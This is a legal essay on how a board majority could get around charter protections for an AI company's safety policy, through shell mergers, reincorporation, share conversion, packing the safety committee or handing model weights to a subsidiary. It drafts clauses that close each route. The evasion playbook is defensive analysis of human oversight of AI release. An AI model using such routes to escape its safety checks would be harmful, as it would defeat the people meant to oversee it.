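In April 1998 Avatex, a company in poor financial health, set up a subsidiary called Xetava. The next day it announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then rename itself Avatex. The preferred shareholders would receive about 73 per cent of the merged company's ordinary shares, and the existing ordinary shareholders would receive the other 27 per cent. The investors who sued alleged that all of the company's value belonged to the preferred shares.

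Their First Series shares had a veto much like BHC's, except that it added the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" after "amendment, alteration or repeal". Two-thirds of the First Series had to consent to any such change to a charter provision if it would materially harm them. The Court of Chancery followed *Warner* and allowed the merger to go ahead without their vote, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed.

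Avatex argued that the six words applied only if it survived a merger and amended its own charter in the process. The court rejected this reading in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998). In a consolidation, two companies combine into a new one and both old charters disappear, so the word "consolidation" would have no effect if Avatex were right. The court reasoned that the drafters must have meant to cover deals that eliminate the charter. Avatex conceded that the merger would make its charter a "legal nullity", and the court treated that as a repeal.

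Veasey then set out what different wordings achieve:

- A veto over an "amendment, alteration or repeal" gives no vote on a merger.
- The same veto with "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives a vote on a merger that amends or repeals charter terms and harms the class by doing so.
- A veto over any merger is broader and doesn't depend on what happens to the charter.

The trust should ask for a veto over any merger. The Avatex investors conceded that the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" would give them no vote if a merger paid them cash for their shares. An investor who receives a fair price may not mind that, but the trust's share is valuable only for its veto, which a cash merger would eliminate. The directors could cite the investors' concession to argue that the trust had no vote on such a merger.

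The investors also argued that Avatex was trying to do indirectly what it couldn't do directly. Five judges in the British *Jackson* case thought a court could stop that kind of workaround. The Delaware court declined to examine the merger's economic substance on this appeal and decided the case on the charter's wording. It left open whether a step the statute permits might still be inequitable. A trust with no merger wording could try that argument, but should not rely on it.

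### Benchmark: a merger the company survives

In 2000, the venture capital firm Benchmark bought preferred shares in Juniper, a young credit card company. CIBC, a Canadian bank, invested $145 million in 2001 and gained voting control. By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million to satisfy its regulators. Only CIBC would provide the money, and the bank wanted new shares that ranked above Benchmark's.

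Benchmark's class had a veto over the creation or issue of any higher-ranking shares, and each series of its shares had a vote on actions that would "materially adversely change the rights, preferences and privileges" of that series. Juniper first considered a charter amendment, saw that these provisions could block it, and switched to a merger. It created a subsidiary and merged it into Juniper, which survived with a rewritten charter. Benchmark and the other early investors' claim on the company's assets in a liquidation would fall from about $115 million to $15 million. The whole deal would cut their stake from about 29 per cent to 7 per cent.

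The day before the merger was due, the Court of Chancery refused to stop it. Noble (2002), in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague*, pointed out that neither provision mentioned mergers, although *Avatex* had shown drafters how to cover them. He also relied on an earlier case, which had held that the words "or otherwise" in a clause about changes made by charter amendment "or otherwise" did not include mergers. A drafter who wants to cover mergers therefore has to use the word "merger".

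Noble was ruling on an emergency request, so he decided only that Benchmark was unlikely to win. He also weighed the risk that Juniper would fall below its capital requirement within weeks. He thought Benchmark's class had a vote on one later step, issuing the new shares, but that CIBC could probably waive this vote under a power the investors had negotiated in 2001. A consenting body should be wary of any clause that lets someone else waive its veto.

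Juniper's charter gave the early investors a vote before the company could "consolidate or merge into any other Corporation (other than a wholly-owned subsidiary Corporation)". The clause didn't apply because the subsidiary merged into Juniper, rather than the reverse. The exception in brackets would be a bigger problem for the trust. Xetava was Avatex's wholly owned subsidiary, so a charter that copied this clause would exempt the kind of merger that Avatex attempted.

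### Greenmont: converting the shares first

By 2007, when the investment firm Greenmont bought Series B preferred shares in the bakery company Mary's Gone Crackers, drafters had learned from *Avatex*. The charter listed twelve actions that the company could not take, "whether by merger, recapitalization or otherwise", without the approval of a majority of the Series B shares. These actions included any charter amendment and anything that "alters or changes" the Series B shares' special rights. But the veto lasted only "for so long as any shares" of Series B remained outstanding.

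Under another clause, all preferred shares would turn into ordinary shares if holders of 51 per cent of them voted for it. That vote counted Series A and Series B together. Series A had fewer rights to lose and appears to have been the larger group. In February 2012 the company asked for consents only from holders who had indicated their support. On 17 February it had enough, and every preferred share became an ordinary share. Later the same day, the board amended the charter to remove the preferred shares' rights.

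The court upheld both steps of this removal, the share conversion and the charter amendment that followed. Parsons (2012), in *Greenmont Capital Partners I, LP v. Mary's Gone Crackers, Inc*, held that the conversion clause was one of the terms of the Series B shares, so using it did not "alter or change" their rights. By the time the board amended the charter, no Series B shares existed and nobody had a veto. Greenmont argued that the two steps should be considered together, but Parsons considered each separately, as Allen had in *Warner*.

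Parsons accepted that Greenmont's reading made sense but rejected it because the charter's language was clear. He wrote that the drafters could have protected the series by, for example, adding "automatic conversion" to the list of twelve actions.

The opinion describes the conversion clause and the veto as "on equal footing". A charter for the example company should therefore say which prevails. It should also omit any clause that lets the board or a wider group of shareholders convert the trust's share.

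### Merging the example company into its own shell

Suppose article 12 is in the example company's charter as first drafted, with no mention of mergers. The four directors could remove it like this:

1. The board votes 4–3 to create a subsidiary, Shell Inc. Its charter copies the company's but leaves out article 12, the Class S share and the Class C share.
2. The board votes 4–3 for an agreement to merge the company into Shell. Each ordinary share becomes an ordinary share in Shell, and so do the trust's Class S share and the nonprofit's Class C share. Shell's board, which the majority chose, also agrees, and the company approves as Shell's only shareholder.
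3. The company's ordinary shareholders approve the merger with more than 50 million of their 100 million votes.
4. The company files the merger with the state. Its charter no longer has any effect, and Shell takes the company's name.
5. The same seven directors, now on Shell's board, vote 4–3 for a safety policy with a looser clause 4.

The trust and the committee cannot veto any step, although repealing article 12 directly would have required the consent of both. After the merger, the trust and the nonprofit each hold only one ordinary vote.

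The ordinary shareholders are the only remaining check, and they may want the looser policy. Their approval is also easier to get if one person has a large share of the votes. A founder with 45 million votes would need only a little over 5 million more.

### Moving to another state or changing the company's form

A company can also leave Delaware without a merger by converting into a company of another state under section 266. In November 2024 the Court of Chancery decided in *Gunderson v. Trade Desk, Inc* (2024) what vote such a move requires. Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, wanted to become a Nevada corporation. Its charter required a supermajority of the voting power to "amend or repeal, or adopt any provision" inconsistent with certain articles. The founder controlled nearly a majority of the votes, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects the Application of a Supermajority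 Stockholder Charter* (Stark, 2024), so it mattered a great deal whether the move needed a simple majority or a supermajority.

The court held that a simple majority could approve the conversion. The conversion would in effect repeal the charter, as Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Proposed Conversion Did Not Trigger* (2025) points out, but the supermajority clause covered only amendments. A charter must explicitly require a larger vote for a conversion, merger or consolidation if one is to apply, according to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024). Section 242(b)(4), which stops a majority from lowering a charter's voting requirement by amendment, would probably not prevent this either, because a conversion is not an amendment.

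Another case from the same period concerned how closely a court will examine directors' reasons for moving a company to another state. Gregory Maffei controlled 43 per cent of the votes in Liberty TripAdvisor, which held 56 per cent of the votes in the travel company Tripadvisor. Both boards approved moves to Nevada in 2023, after presentations explaining that Nevada law gave directors more protection from lawsuits. As the companies' lawyers noted, Delaware's legislature had cut the vote needed to leave the state from unanimity to a bare majority. Both moves passed, but they would have failed without the votes Maffei controlled, because only 5.4 per cent of Tripadvisor's minority shareholders and 30.4 per cent of Liberty TripAdvisor's voted for them.

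Two shareholders sued. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery refused to block the move but allowed a claim for damages to continue, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Long Way Out* (2024). The court applied the "entire fairness" test, under which the people who control a company must show that a deal was fair to the other shareholders. A year later, in *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed this and applied the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that the directors acted properly. It did so because the shareholders had not alleged any existing or threatened litigation that the move would affect, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court* (2025).

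The decision is about the duties of directors and controllers, so it doesn't stop a charter from giving the trust a veto over a move. But a trust without a veto has little chance of defeating a move afterwards. If the trust already has a claim against the directors, it should put the claim in writing before they vote to move, since a court might examine a move more closely if it helps them escape a known dispute.

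Relocation can weaken the trust even if the new charter copies article 12 word for word. The class vote in section 242(b)(2) is Delaware law, and the trust would have to find out what Nevada law provides instead. Liberty TripAdvisor's directors heard that Nevada holds directors personally liable for a breach of duty only if it involves intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Tripadvisor's directors also heard that Nevada has less case law and that its courts may be less predictable.

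A conversion can also change the kind of company. Mary's Gone Crackers began as a California limited liability company and became a Delaware corporation in 2007. A corporation that became a limited liability company would replace its charter with an operating agreement, which need not include article 12 or provide for any special shares.

### Giving the model to a company with no policy

All of these routes need a shareholder vote, but the directors may not need one to move the model instead of changing the company. Clause 4 forbids only "the company" from releasing a dangerous model. The board could vote 4–3 to create a subsidiary with no safety policy and send it a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, could then release the model.

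The trust would argue that the company released the model by handing it to the subsidiary to release. This is a good argument, but the trust would have to win it in court, perhaps after the release. The board could also lend the company's engineers and computers to the subsidiary and let the subsidiary train the next model itself.

Ordinary investor protections are a poor fit for this problem. Juniper's early investors could vote before the company disposed of "all or substantially all" of its assets, and Warner's merger clause also covered sales on that scale. Section 271 of Delaware's corporate law sets the same threshold for a shareholder vote on asset sales. One dangerous model may be too small a part of a large developer's assets to meet that threshold. A company that copies or licenses the weights still has everything it had before, so it may not have disposed of anything. Investors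 can accept these gaps because a company that keeps its assets keeps most of its value, but a single copy of the weights is enough to defeat a safety policy.

A similar problem arises if a rival buys control of the example company without merging with it, much as Time bought half of Warner's shares before any merger. Article 12 would stay in place, but it would not bind the rival's own laboratory, and the new owner could ask the company for its model. The charter can bar the company from sending the weights or its engineers to a developer that hasn't accepted the policy, though it can't stop engineers from resigning and joining the rival's laboratory.

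### Wording for each route

The company could add these paragraphs to article 12, which already protects itself against amendment:

> (6) The company may not merge or consolidate with any other company, including its own subsidiary, without the written consent of the holders of the Class S share and the Class C share. This applies whether or not the company survives.
>
> (7) The company may not become another kind of company, or move its incorporation to another state or country, without the same consents.
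>
> (8) Nobody may convert, redeem, exchange or cancel the Class S share or the Class C share without its holder's written consent, whatever else this charter says.
>
> (9) Without the same consents, the company may not give anyone, including a subsidiary or an affiliate, the weights of a model that the safety policy covers, or staff or computers to build one. No consent is needed if the recipient has first signed an agreement with both holders to follow the safety policy and this article as if it were the company.
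>
> (10) The consent rights in paragraphs (6) to (9) are special rights of the Class S share and the Class C share.

The drafter should also change the opening of paragraph (1) to "A loosening of the safety policy, or any change to this article, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise". This is the *Avatex* wording, with "conversion" added because of *Trade Desk*. It is a backup in case a court reads one of the new paragraphs narrowly.

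With these paragraphs in the charter, the board can still create Shell and approve the agreement to merge into it, each by a 4–3 vote. But paragraph (6) then requires the consent of the trust and of the nonprofit, which votes as the committee decides. If the trust refuses, the merger can't go ahead, even if the shareholders cast all 100 million votes for it.

The four directors might instead merge Shell into the company, as Juniper did with its subsidiary. Paragraph (6) covers this because it applies whether or not the company survives. Paying the trust cash for its share doesn't help them either, since consent is required whatever the trust receives.

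The table compares the approvals that each route needs at the example company.

| Route | Article 12 as first drafted | With the new paragraphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the charter to delete article 12 | Four directors, over 50 million votes, the trust and the committee | The same |
| Merge into Shell, or merge Shell into the company | Four directors and over 50 million votes | Also the trust and the committee |
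| Convert into a Nevada corporation | Four directors and over 50 million votes | Also the trust and the committee |
| Convert the trust's share under a conversion clause in the charter | Whoever the conversion clause names | Also the trust |
| Copy a model to a subsidiary with no policy | Four directors | Also the trust and the committee, unless the subsidiary first accepts the policy |

A veto over every merger could bankrupt the example company if it were as short of money as Juniper was and the trust refused a rescue merger for unrelated reasons. Investors may also pay less for shares in a company that two outside bodies can stop from selling itself. A company that finds paragraph (6) too broad could exempt a merger if the surviving company's charter contains article 12 in full and the trust and the nonprofit receive identical shares in it. The exemption should depend on those two conditions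 rather than on who owns the other company, the test Juniper used, because ownership doesn't determine what a charter contains.

### Strict reading and bargaining power

Delaware's judges have good reasons not to read vetoes according to their purpose, though doing so could have avoided much of this drafting. Preferred shareholders get their special rights from a contract, and every extra right they hold limits the other shareholders, who relied on the same charter when they bought their shares. Judges therefore require special rights to be clearly expressed and will not presume them. If judges filled gaps according to what seemed fair, companies could not tell which investors had to approve a deal.

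Investors can also negotiate their own protections. Benchmark had made about 50 investments in preferred stock in five years, and its representative knew that investors sometimes negotiate votes on mergers. Strine, a Delaware judge, wrote that a board has no duty to favour preferred shareholders over ordinary shareholders beyond what the preferred shareholders' contract requires. *Court Of Chancery Interprets Preferred Stock Rights*, by the law firm Morris James, concludes from *Greenmont* that anyone who wants a veto in a charter "had better be clear and complete".

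This reasoning is much weaker for a safety body. The trust and the committee usually invest no money, so they can't threaten to withhold it. The company's lawyers may write the charter before the trust has any trustees. Clause 4 protects members of the public, who take no part in the negotiation and can't demand a lower share price to make up for a weak veto.

Investors don't always bargain for the terms they rely on either. Warner had copied one of the clauses that Chris-Craft and BHC relied on from earlier issues of preferred stock, so the two companies never negotiated it. Allen knew this but still read the clause as the work of experts who understood merger law.

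*Avatex* recognises a doctrine that might help the trust. If a company drafts a hopelessly ambiguous term that could mislead a reasonable investor, a court should read the term against the company. But under the existing cases, a veto that leaves out mergers probably isn't ambiguous, so a court is likely to hold the trust to the same standard as Benchmark.

A safety body therefore has to get the charter wording it wants when the company needs something from it. Trustees have most influence before they accept their roles, when the company wants to announce them, and they can refuse to serve until their own Delaware lawyer has approved the charter. They may get another chance when a new investment needs their consent. Benchmark had such a chance in 2001, when CIBC's investment in Juniper required the early investors' approval. The early investors used their right to approve it to limit CIBC's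 power to waive their vetoes, but they did not get a veto over the kind of merger that Juniper used against them the following year.

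## Stopping the board from choosing who consents

Article 12 now requires the safety committee's consent for an amendment, a merger or a move to Nevada. But it doesn't fix how many people sit on the committee or who chooses them. At the example company the board decides both by resolution, so the four directors can leave article 12 alone and change the committee instead:

1. They vote 4–3 to enlarge the committee from three members to seven.
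2. They vote 4–3 to fill the four new seats with people who want to release the model.
3. They ask the committee to approve a looser clause 4. The three original members refuse and the four new ones agree.
4. The nonprofit votes the Class C share in favour, as it must when a majority of the committee agrees.

Only the trust can now block the change. If the board also chooses the trustees, it can appoint people who will consent, and so obtain every consent that article 12 requires. Article 12 protects its own wording, but that doesn't prevent this, because the wording stays the same. South Africa's government used this method in the 1950s to get around a rule that also protected its own wording.

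### South Africa's two-thirds rule

The South Africa Act 1909, a British statute, joined four colonies into one country and served as its constitution. In one of the four, the Cape, men of any race could vote if they met an education test and a property or income test. Under section 35, Parliament could disqualify these voters because of their race only if its two houses, the House of Assembly and the Senate, sat together and two-thirds of all their members agreed at the final reading. Section 152 required the same procedure for changing section 35 or section 152 itself, so the voters had the double entrenchment that Hungary's four-fifths clause lacked.

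Parliament followed this procedure in 1936, when it removed Black voters from the Cape's common roll by 169 votes to 11. The National Party, which came to power in 1948, wanted to remove the voters it classified as Coloured, most of them of mixed descent, but it didn't have a two-thirds majority.

The South African government first tried to ignore the rule. The Separate Representation of Voters Act 1951 moved Coloured voters to a separate roll, and the two houses passed it sitting separately, by simple majorities. The government argued that Britain had made South Africa's Parliament fully sovereign in 1931, so Parliament no longer had to follow a procedure set by a British statute. In March 1952 the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously held the Act invalid. Chief Justice Centlivres reasoned that a country can be sovereign even if its legislature must follow a set procedure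 for some laws.

Parliament then passed another Act by simple majorities, making its own members a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overturn the judges' rulings. The new court met in August and reversed the March judgment. In November the Appellate Division struck down this Act too, again unanimously, because the High Court of Parliament was only Parliament under another name. The judges thought that section 152 would give voters no real protection if they couldn't enforce it before an independent court.

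The government called joint sittings in 1953 and 1954 and fell short of two-thirds both times. In 1955 it changed who would sit by passing the Senate Act, which enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, gave the larger provinces more seats, and let the majority party in each province take all of that province's elected seats. Section 152 did not protect the Senate's size or the way its members were chosen, so Parliament could pass the Act by simple majorities.

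After the new Senate election, the National Party held 77 of the 89 seats. A joint sitting now had 248 members, including 159 from the House of Assembly, so a two-thirds majority took 166 votes. With its 77 senators, the government needed 89 votes from the House, where it had won 94 seats in 1953. In February 1956 a joint sitting revalidated the 1951 Act with more than 170 votes and removed section 35 from the list of protected sections.

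### The Collins case

The opponents went back to court in *Collins v Minister of the Interior* (reported in 1957). By then the government had also enlarged the court. A 1955 Act required 11 judges to hear any case about the validity of an Act of Parliament, and the government appointed the extra judges. The court upheld the Senate Act and the 1956 Act by ten to one. The new appointments don't fully explain the result, because Centlivres, who had led the court in both 1952 decisions, wrote the main judgment.

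He considered the two Acts separately. Parliament could change the Senate by simple majorities, so the Senate Act was valid. The enlarged Senate was therefore one of the two houses of Parliament, and the joint sitting that included it had met the two-thirds requirement. The government's reason for enlarging the Senate did not matter, because a legislature that has a power may use it for any purpose.

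Justice Schreiner, who dissented, considered the Acts together. He thought the government had assembled this Senate for a single vote, by a method that came close to nominating its members. In his view, such a body was not a "House" under section 152. His reading would still have allowed ordinary reforms of the Senate, but judges would have had to decide which reforms were ordinary by asking why Parliament made them. Parliament cut the Senate to 54 members in 1960, after the voters had been removed, which supports his account of the purpose.

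Schreiner reasoned much like the five British judges in *Jackson* who would have stopped the Commons from postponing an election in two steps. The majority he disagreed with was closer to the Delaware judges who ruled on mergers and share conversions. New South Wales avoided the problem because its rule gave the final decision to the voters, whom no government could appoint.

One Delaware case offers the trust some help. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), a shareholder asked the other shareholders to enlarge Atlas's board from seven to fifteen and elect eight new directors, who would have formed a majority. The board quickly added two directors of its own choice. The charter allowed no more than fifteen, so the shareholder's candidates could now win only six seats. The board had the legal power to make the two appointments, but Allen, who decided *Warner* the following year, struck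 them down because their main purpose was to defeat a shareholder vote.

The trust and the nonprofit hold shares, so they could cite *Blasius* against the enlarged committee. But that case protected shareholders who were electing directors, and a court may not extend it to a committee of outsiders that the board created. Fixing the committee's membership in the charter would be safer.

### Ben & Jerry's independent board

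The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a contract with unusually detailed rules on the membership of its independent board. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the company's political campaigning, which Ben & Jerry's calls its social mission, to that board. In *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, Cohen (2022), one of the founders, gave a New York court a copy of the merger agreement. The agreement let the board stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably found the action inconsistent with the essential integrity of the brand.

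The agreement fixed most of the terms that South Africa's constitution had left open:

- The board would have 11 members. Seven were independent "Class I" directors, an outside company chose two, and Unilever's American subsidiary Conopco chose one. The chief executive, whom Conopco appointed after consulting the board, was the last.
- Members served for one year. Each class named its own candidates, and Conopco had to elect them.
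- Conopco had to remove a director if a majority of that director's class asked in writing. It could not "otherwise remove" anyone except its own nominee and a departing chief executive.
- A director could personally enforce the terms on appointment and removal, and nobody could amend a term without the signature of those entitled to enforce it.

Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, described the arrangement as permanent, saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Ben & Jerry's Foundation and former directors quote him in their joint brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

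But the drafters left several loopholes. They put the membership terms in an agreement, while the charter attached to it didn't mention classes of directors. The charter also let the board set its own size and amend the bylaws. The agreement barred a few people from serving, such as directors who publicly disparaged the sale in 2000, but it didn't prohibit new eligibility conditions. It also required every director to follow Unilever's code of business conduct. Each class filled its own empty seats, and the agreement didn't say what would happen if a class had no members left.

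### The nine-year limit

In December 2025 Unilever split off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. Nine days later Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced that directors could serve for no more than nine years, counting the years they had already served. It also asked every director to reaffirm their commitment to Magnum's code of business integrity. Three directors became ineligible, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025). Earlier that month she had refused to resign and called the efforts to remove her an attempt to "undermine the authority of the board itself".

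By late January 2026, six of the eight directors were gone. The remaining two had links to Magnum or to Unilever, which was still a major shareholder, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that the former directors call these events a purge, while Unilever calls them a lawful application of governance rules. In its announcement, Ben & Jerry's said that the limit matched Magnum's own governance model and standard corporate codes, and that the changes would help the social mission last. In court, the owners argued that they had amended the bylaws properly, that the amendments codified existing requirements, and that the directors had waived any objection.

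The former directors answer that making someone ineligible is removal under another label, and that no majority of Class I directors had requested it. According to the brief from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, they also allege that:

- most of the independent directors whom Magnum removed had served for less than nine years;
- the new code would have given Magnum control over directors' personal phones and social media devices;
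- Magnum's chief executive welcomed a new Class I director, Chris Miller, as "excellent news", and days later Magnum rejected him under bylaws that it had amended after his appointment and backdated;
- Magnum changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent directors.

The owners' case looks stronger on the code than on the term limit. Directors had agreed in 2000 to follow Unilever's code, though it is arguable whether that covers a later code from another company that includes control over personal phones. The agreement has no term limit. Conopco had promised to elect whoever the Class I directors named, and nothing in the agreement let it narrow their choice, though the owners could say that declining to re-elect someone at the end of a one-year term isn't removal.

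The case for a term limit was reasonable, since Mittal had served for 18 years and many companies and charities limit directors' terms. If the agreement had included a limit from the start, the owner would have had less excuse to write its own. Under the agreement, the owner also could not remove an independent director for misconduct without the other directors' support. In September 2026 Magnum alleged that Mittal had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. A neutral decision-maker could have examined such allegations before anyone lost a seat.

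### The lawsuit so far

The independent directors had sued Unilever in November 2024 over what they called censorship, and later added the new rules to their complaint. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the agreement didn't let the directors sue on the company's behalf, but allowed them to challenge the new eligibility rules. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reported that he acknowledged the limits on their power to sue were "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board.

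The court has not yet decided whether the nine-year limit was valid, and Magnum hasn't waited for an answer. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that Cohen said the company had added them improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). They may prove independent in practice, but the Class I directors were supposed to choose their own successors, and the January departures had left none in office to do so.

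Even if the former directors win, the board will have worked without them for many months. A safety committee in that position could win its case only after the company had released the model. A member who disputes their removal should therefore keep the seat until someone independent decides the case.

### Issuing more votes

When consent depends on a vote by holders of shares or debt, one side can change the vote count without replacing any of the holders. Wesco, an aircraft parts distributor that trades as Incora, did this in 2022 when it needed cash. It owed about $900 million on notes that were due in 2026 and secured by its assets. Releasing that collateral required consent from the holders of two-thirds of the notes by value. A group of investors willing to lend more held over half of the notes but less than two-thirds.

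Wesco needed the consent of only a simple majority to issue more notes. The group voted for this and bought $250 million of new notes, which gave it the two-thirds share needed to release the security. It then released the security and exchanged its own notes for new ones with a better claim on the assets. This left the other holders of the 2026 notes without security.

Two-thirds of the notes was $600 million of $900 million before the new issue, and about $767 million of $1,150 million afterwards. The new notes supplied $250 million of the $767 million, so the group needed only about $517 million of the original notes, or 57 per cent.

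In July 2024 a bankruptcy judge in Texas, Marvin Isgur, ruled for the holders who had lost their security. He compared the steps to falling dominoes and reasoned that the vote to issue more notes also needed two-thirds, because it led directly to the release. In December 2025 a federal district judge, Randy Crane, rejected this reasoning. He concluded that the first vote released nothing and needed only a majority, and that the group had its two-thirds by the second vote. Schreiner and Centlivres disagreed in the same way, and in both disputes the judge who took the steps separately prevailed.

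The trust is safe from this because article 12 allows only one Class S share and one Class C share. The ordinary shareholders are more exposed. Suppose holders of 40 million of the 100 million votes favour deleting article 12 and the rest oppose it. If the charter already authorises more ordinary shares, the board could issue 25 million to an investor who favours the deletion, giving its supporters 65 million of 125 million votes. The deletion would still need the consent of the trust and the committee, but the shareholders who oppose it could no longer block it.

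### Terms that need the same protection

Changing any of these terms could make the committee's consent meaningless, so a company should make all of them as hard to change as the veto itself.

| Term | How four directors could use it | What the charter should provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Enlarge the committee to seven and fill four seats | Three members |
| Appointment | Choose people who favour the release | The other members fill each seat |
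| Removal | Dismiss two members and replace them | Removal only for misconduct or incapacity, after an independent finding |
| Eligibility | Require members to sign a code that two of them can't accept | No conditions except those in the charter |
| Term | Limit service to two years, counting past years | A fixed term from the start |
| Quorum | Let one member hold a valid meeting while the others are away | Two votes in favour, however many attend |
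| Vacancies | Leave two seats empty so that one member decides | An empty seat never counts as consent, and someone outside the board fills an empty committee |
| Budget | Stop paying for lawyers and technical advice until the committee agrees | A fixed yearly sum, paid in advance |
| New share issues | Issue more Class C shares to a friendly investor | One Class C share, with a class vote on any increase |

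A company can influence a body through funding as effectively as through appointments. After an audit of the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company made further funding conditional on changes that included term limits for the trustees. Ben & Jerry's said the audit had found serious weaknesses in financial controls and conflicts of interest, but the former directors say it found no wrongdoing. The merger agreement had left room for this dispute by allowing funding to end, after the first ten years, if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". A committee's budget shouldn't depend on whether the company approves of its work.

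The example company could add these paragraphs to article 12:

> (11) The safety committee has three members. Each serves one term of six years. The committee consents only if two members vote in favour. (12) The remaining members fill an empty seat. If no members remain, the trust fills all three seats. (13) A member leaves early only by resigning, or if an independent arbitrator finds serious misconduct or lasting incapacity. The member keeps the seat and the vote until the arbitrator decides. (14) Nobody may add a condition for serving on the committee, whether in the bylaws, a code of conduct or a contract. During the term and for two years afterwards, a member may not own shares in the company, or accept money or work from it apart from the committee's fixed fee. (15) Each January the company pays the nonprofit $3 million, adjusted for inflation, for the committee's costs. The committee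 decides how to spend it.

Because paragraph (1) covers "any change to this article", these terms now have the same protection as the veto. If the four directors vote to enlarge the committee to seven, their resolution conflicts with the charter and has no effect. To amend the charter, they would need the consent of two of the three members they are trying to outvote. A bylaw on eligibility would also fail because it would conflict with the charter. Magnum could argue that its bylaws were valid because the promise they contradicted was in a contract, not in the charter.

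The ban on outside payments in paragraph (14) addresses the risk that a company that can't remove a committee member might offer that member an incentive to resign. The former directors allege that Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent position in a nonprofit that Unilever would fund, if she resigned and the independent directors dropped their lawsuit.

Two other documents need matching terms. The nonprofit's founding document should bind its directors to follow the committee that article 12 describes. Otherwise, the directors could recognise a different committee. The trust deed should fix the number of trustees and how they are chosen, removed and paid. The trustees could elect their own successors, as Anthropic's do.

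When a committee chooses its own members, three people who agree can pick successors who agree with them, and nobody can remove a member merely for poor judgment. The six-year limit helps a little, and the company could reduce the risk further by having a scientific academy nominate candidates. It could also let the board object to a candidate once, with reasons, as long as the committee makes the final choice. Otherwise, the board could reject every candidate and keep the seats empty until the committee names someone the board likes.

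## Deciding which votes can still change the rule

Article 12 lets the trust and the committee indefinitely refuse to approve a looser policy, and the board can no longer replace the people who refuse. This helps when directors want to release a dangerous model, but it is a problem if the policy contains a mistake that the trustees won't correct.

The example company could make the rule permanent. It could let only the named bodies change it, which is roughly what article 12 does, although Delaware law also requires a vote of the ordinary shareholders. Or it could add an override vote, usually a large shareholder majority, that can change the rule without a named body's agreement.

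### A rule nobody can change

More than 70 national constitutions contain provisions that nobody may amend, according to Böckenförde. Germany protects basic human rights this way, and Honduras protects presidential term limits. Drafters often write such provisions after a conflict or dictatorship to keep old abuses from returning.

The advantage of a permanent rule is that nobody can release the four directors from clause 4, so they gain nothing by wearing down a trustee or offering a committee member a job.

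But nobody can correct a permanent rule either. Suppose a new vaccine makes one kind of biological weapon harmless, but clause 4 still forbids the release of a valuable medical model because it would help someone build that weapon. All seven directors, the trust, the committee and every shareholder might want an exception and be unable to make one. They would probably avoid the rule by moving the business to a new company, and having done that once, they could do it again when a model really is dangerous.

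Böckenförde adds that unamendable provisions shift power to judges, who may have to decide whether an amendment is allowed. South Africa's present constitution avoids this. Most amendments need two-thirds of the National Assembly, but changing the founding principles in section 1, such as universal adult suffrage and the rule of law, takes three-quarters. Elected representatives keep the final decision on these principles, though they will find it very hard to change them.

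### A rule that only the named bodies can change

Under article 12, the company can fix the vaccine problem if the trust and the committee agree. Both are made up of people whose job is to think about safety and who gain nothing from a release.

One objection is that the rule binds people who never accepted it. Thomas Jefferson made the general argument in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" (reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Thomas Jefferson*). He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years. American courts hold that one legislature may not bind its successors, a principle that Posner and Vermeule reappraise in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002).

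Madison was sceptical of Jefferson's argument. In his reply, published by the University of Chicago Press, he distinguished constitutions and ordinary laws from laws containing "stipulations" that a legislature can't revoke at will. A consent rule resembles such a law if staff, investors or regulators relied on it when they dealt with the company. Companies also routinely bind later boards, for example by signing a 20-year lease. Shareholders, unlike citizens, choose to join and can read the charter first, though in a private company they may find it hard to sell their shares.

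The other objection is that the trustees may refuse to correct a mistaken policy. The usual reply is that wrongly releasing a model is harder to undo than wrongly withholding one, because a company can release a withheld model next year but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. This is a good reason to make loosening the policy harder than tightening it, but a weaker reason to give anyone an unlimited veto, because delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who needed the medical model.

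### A rule with an override vote

Anthropic's trust arrangement includes an override. An override provides a way around a trust that has become unreasonable or stopped functioning. It may also reassure investors, who might otherwise refuse to put billions into a company that a few outsiders can block forever.

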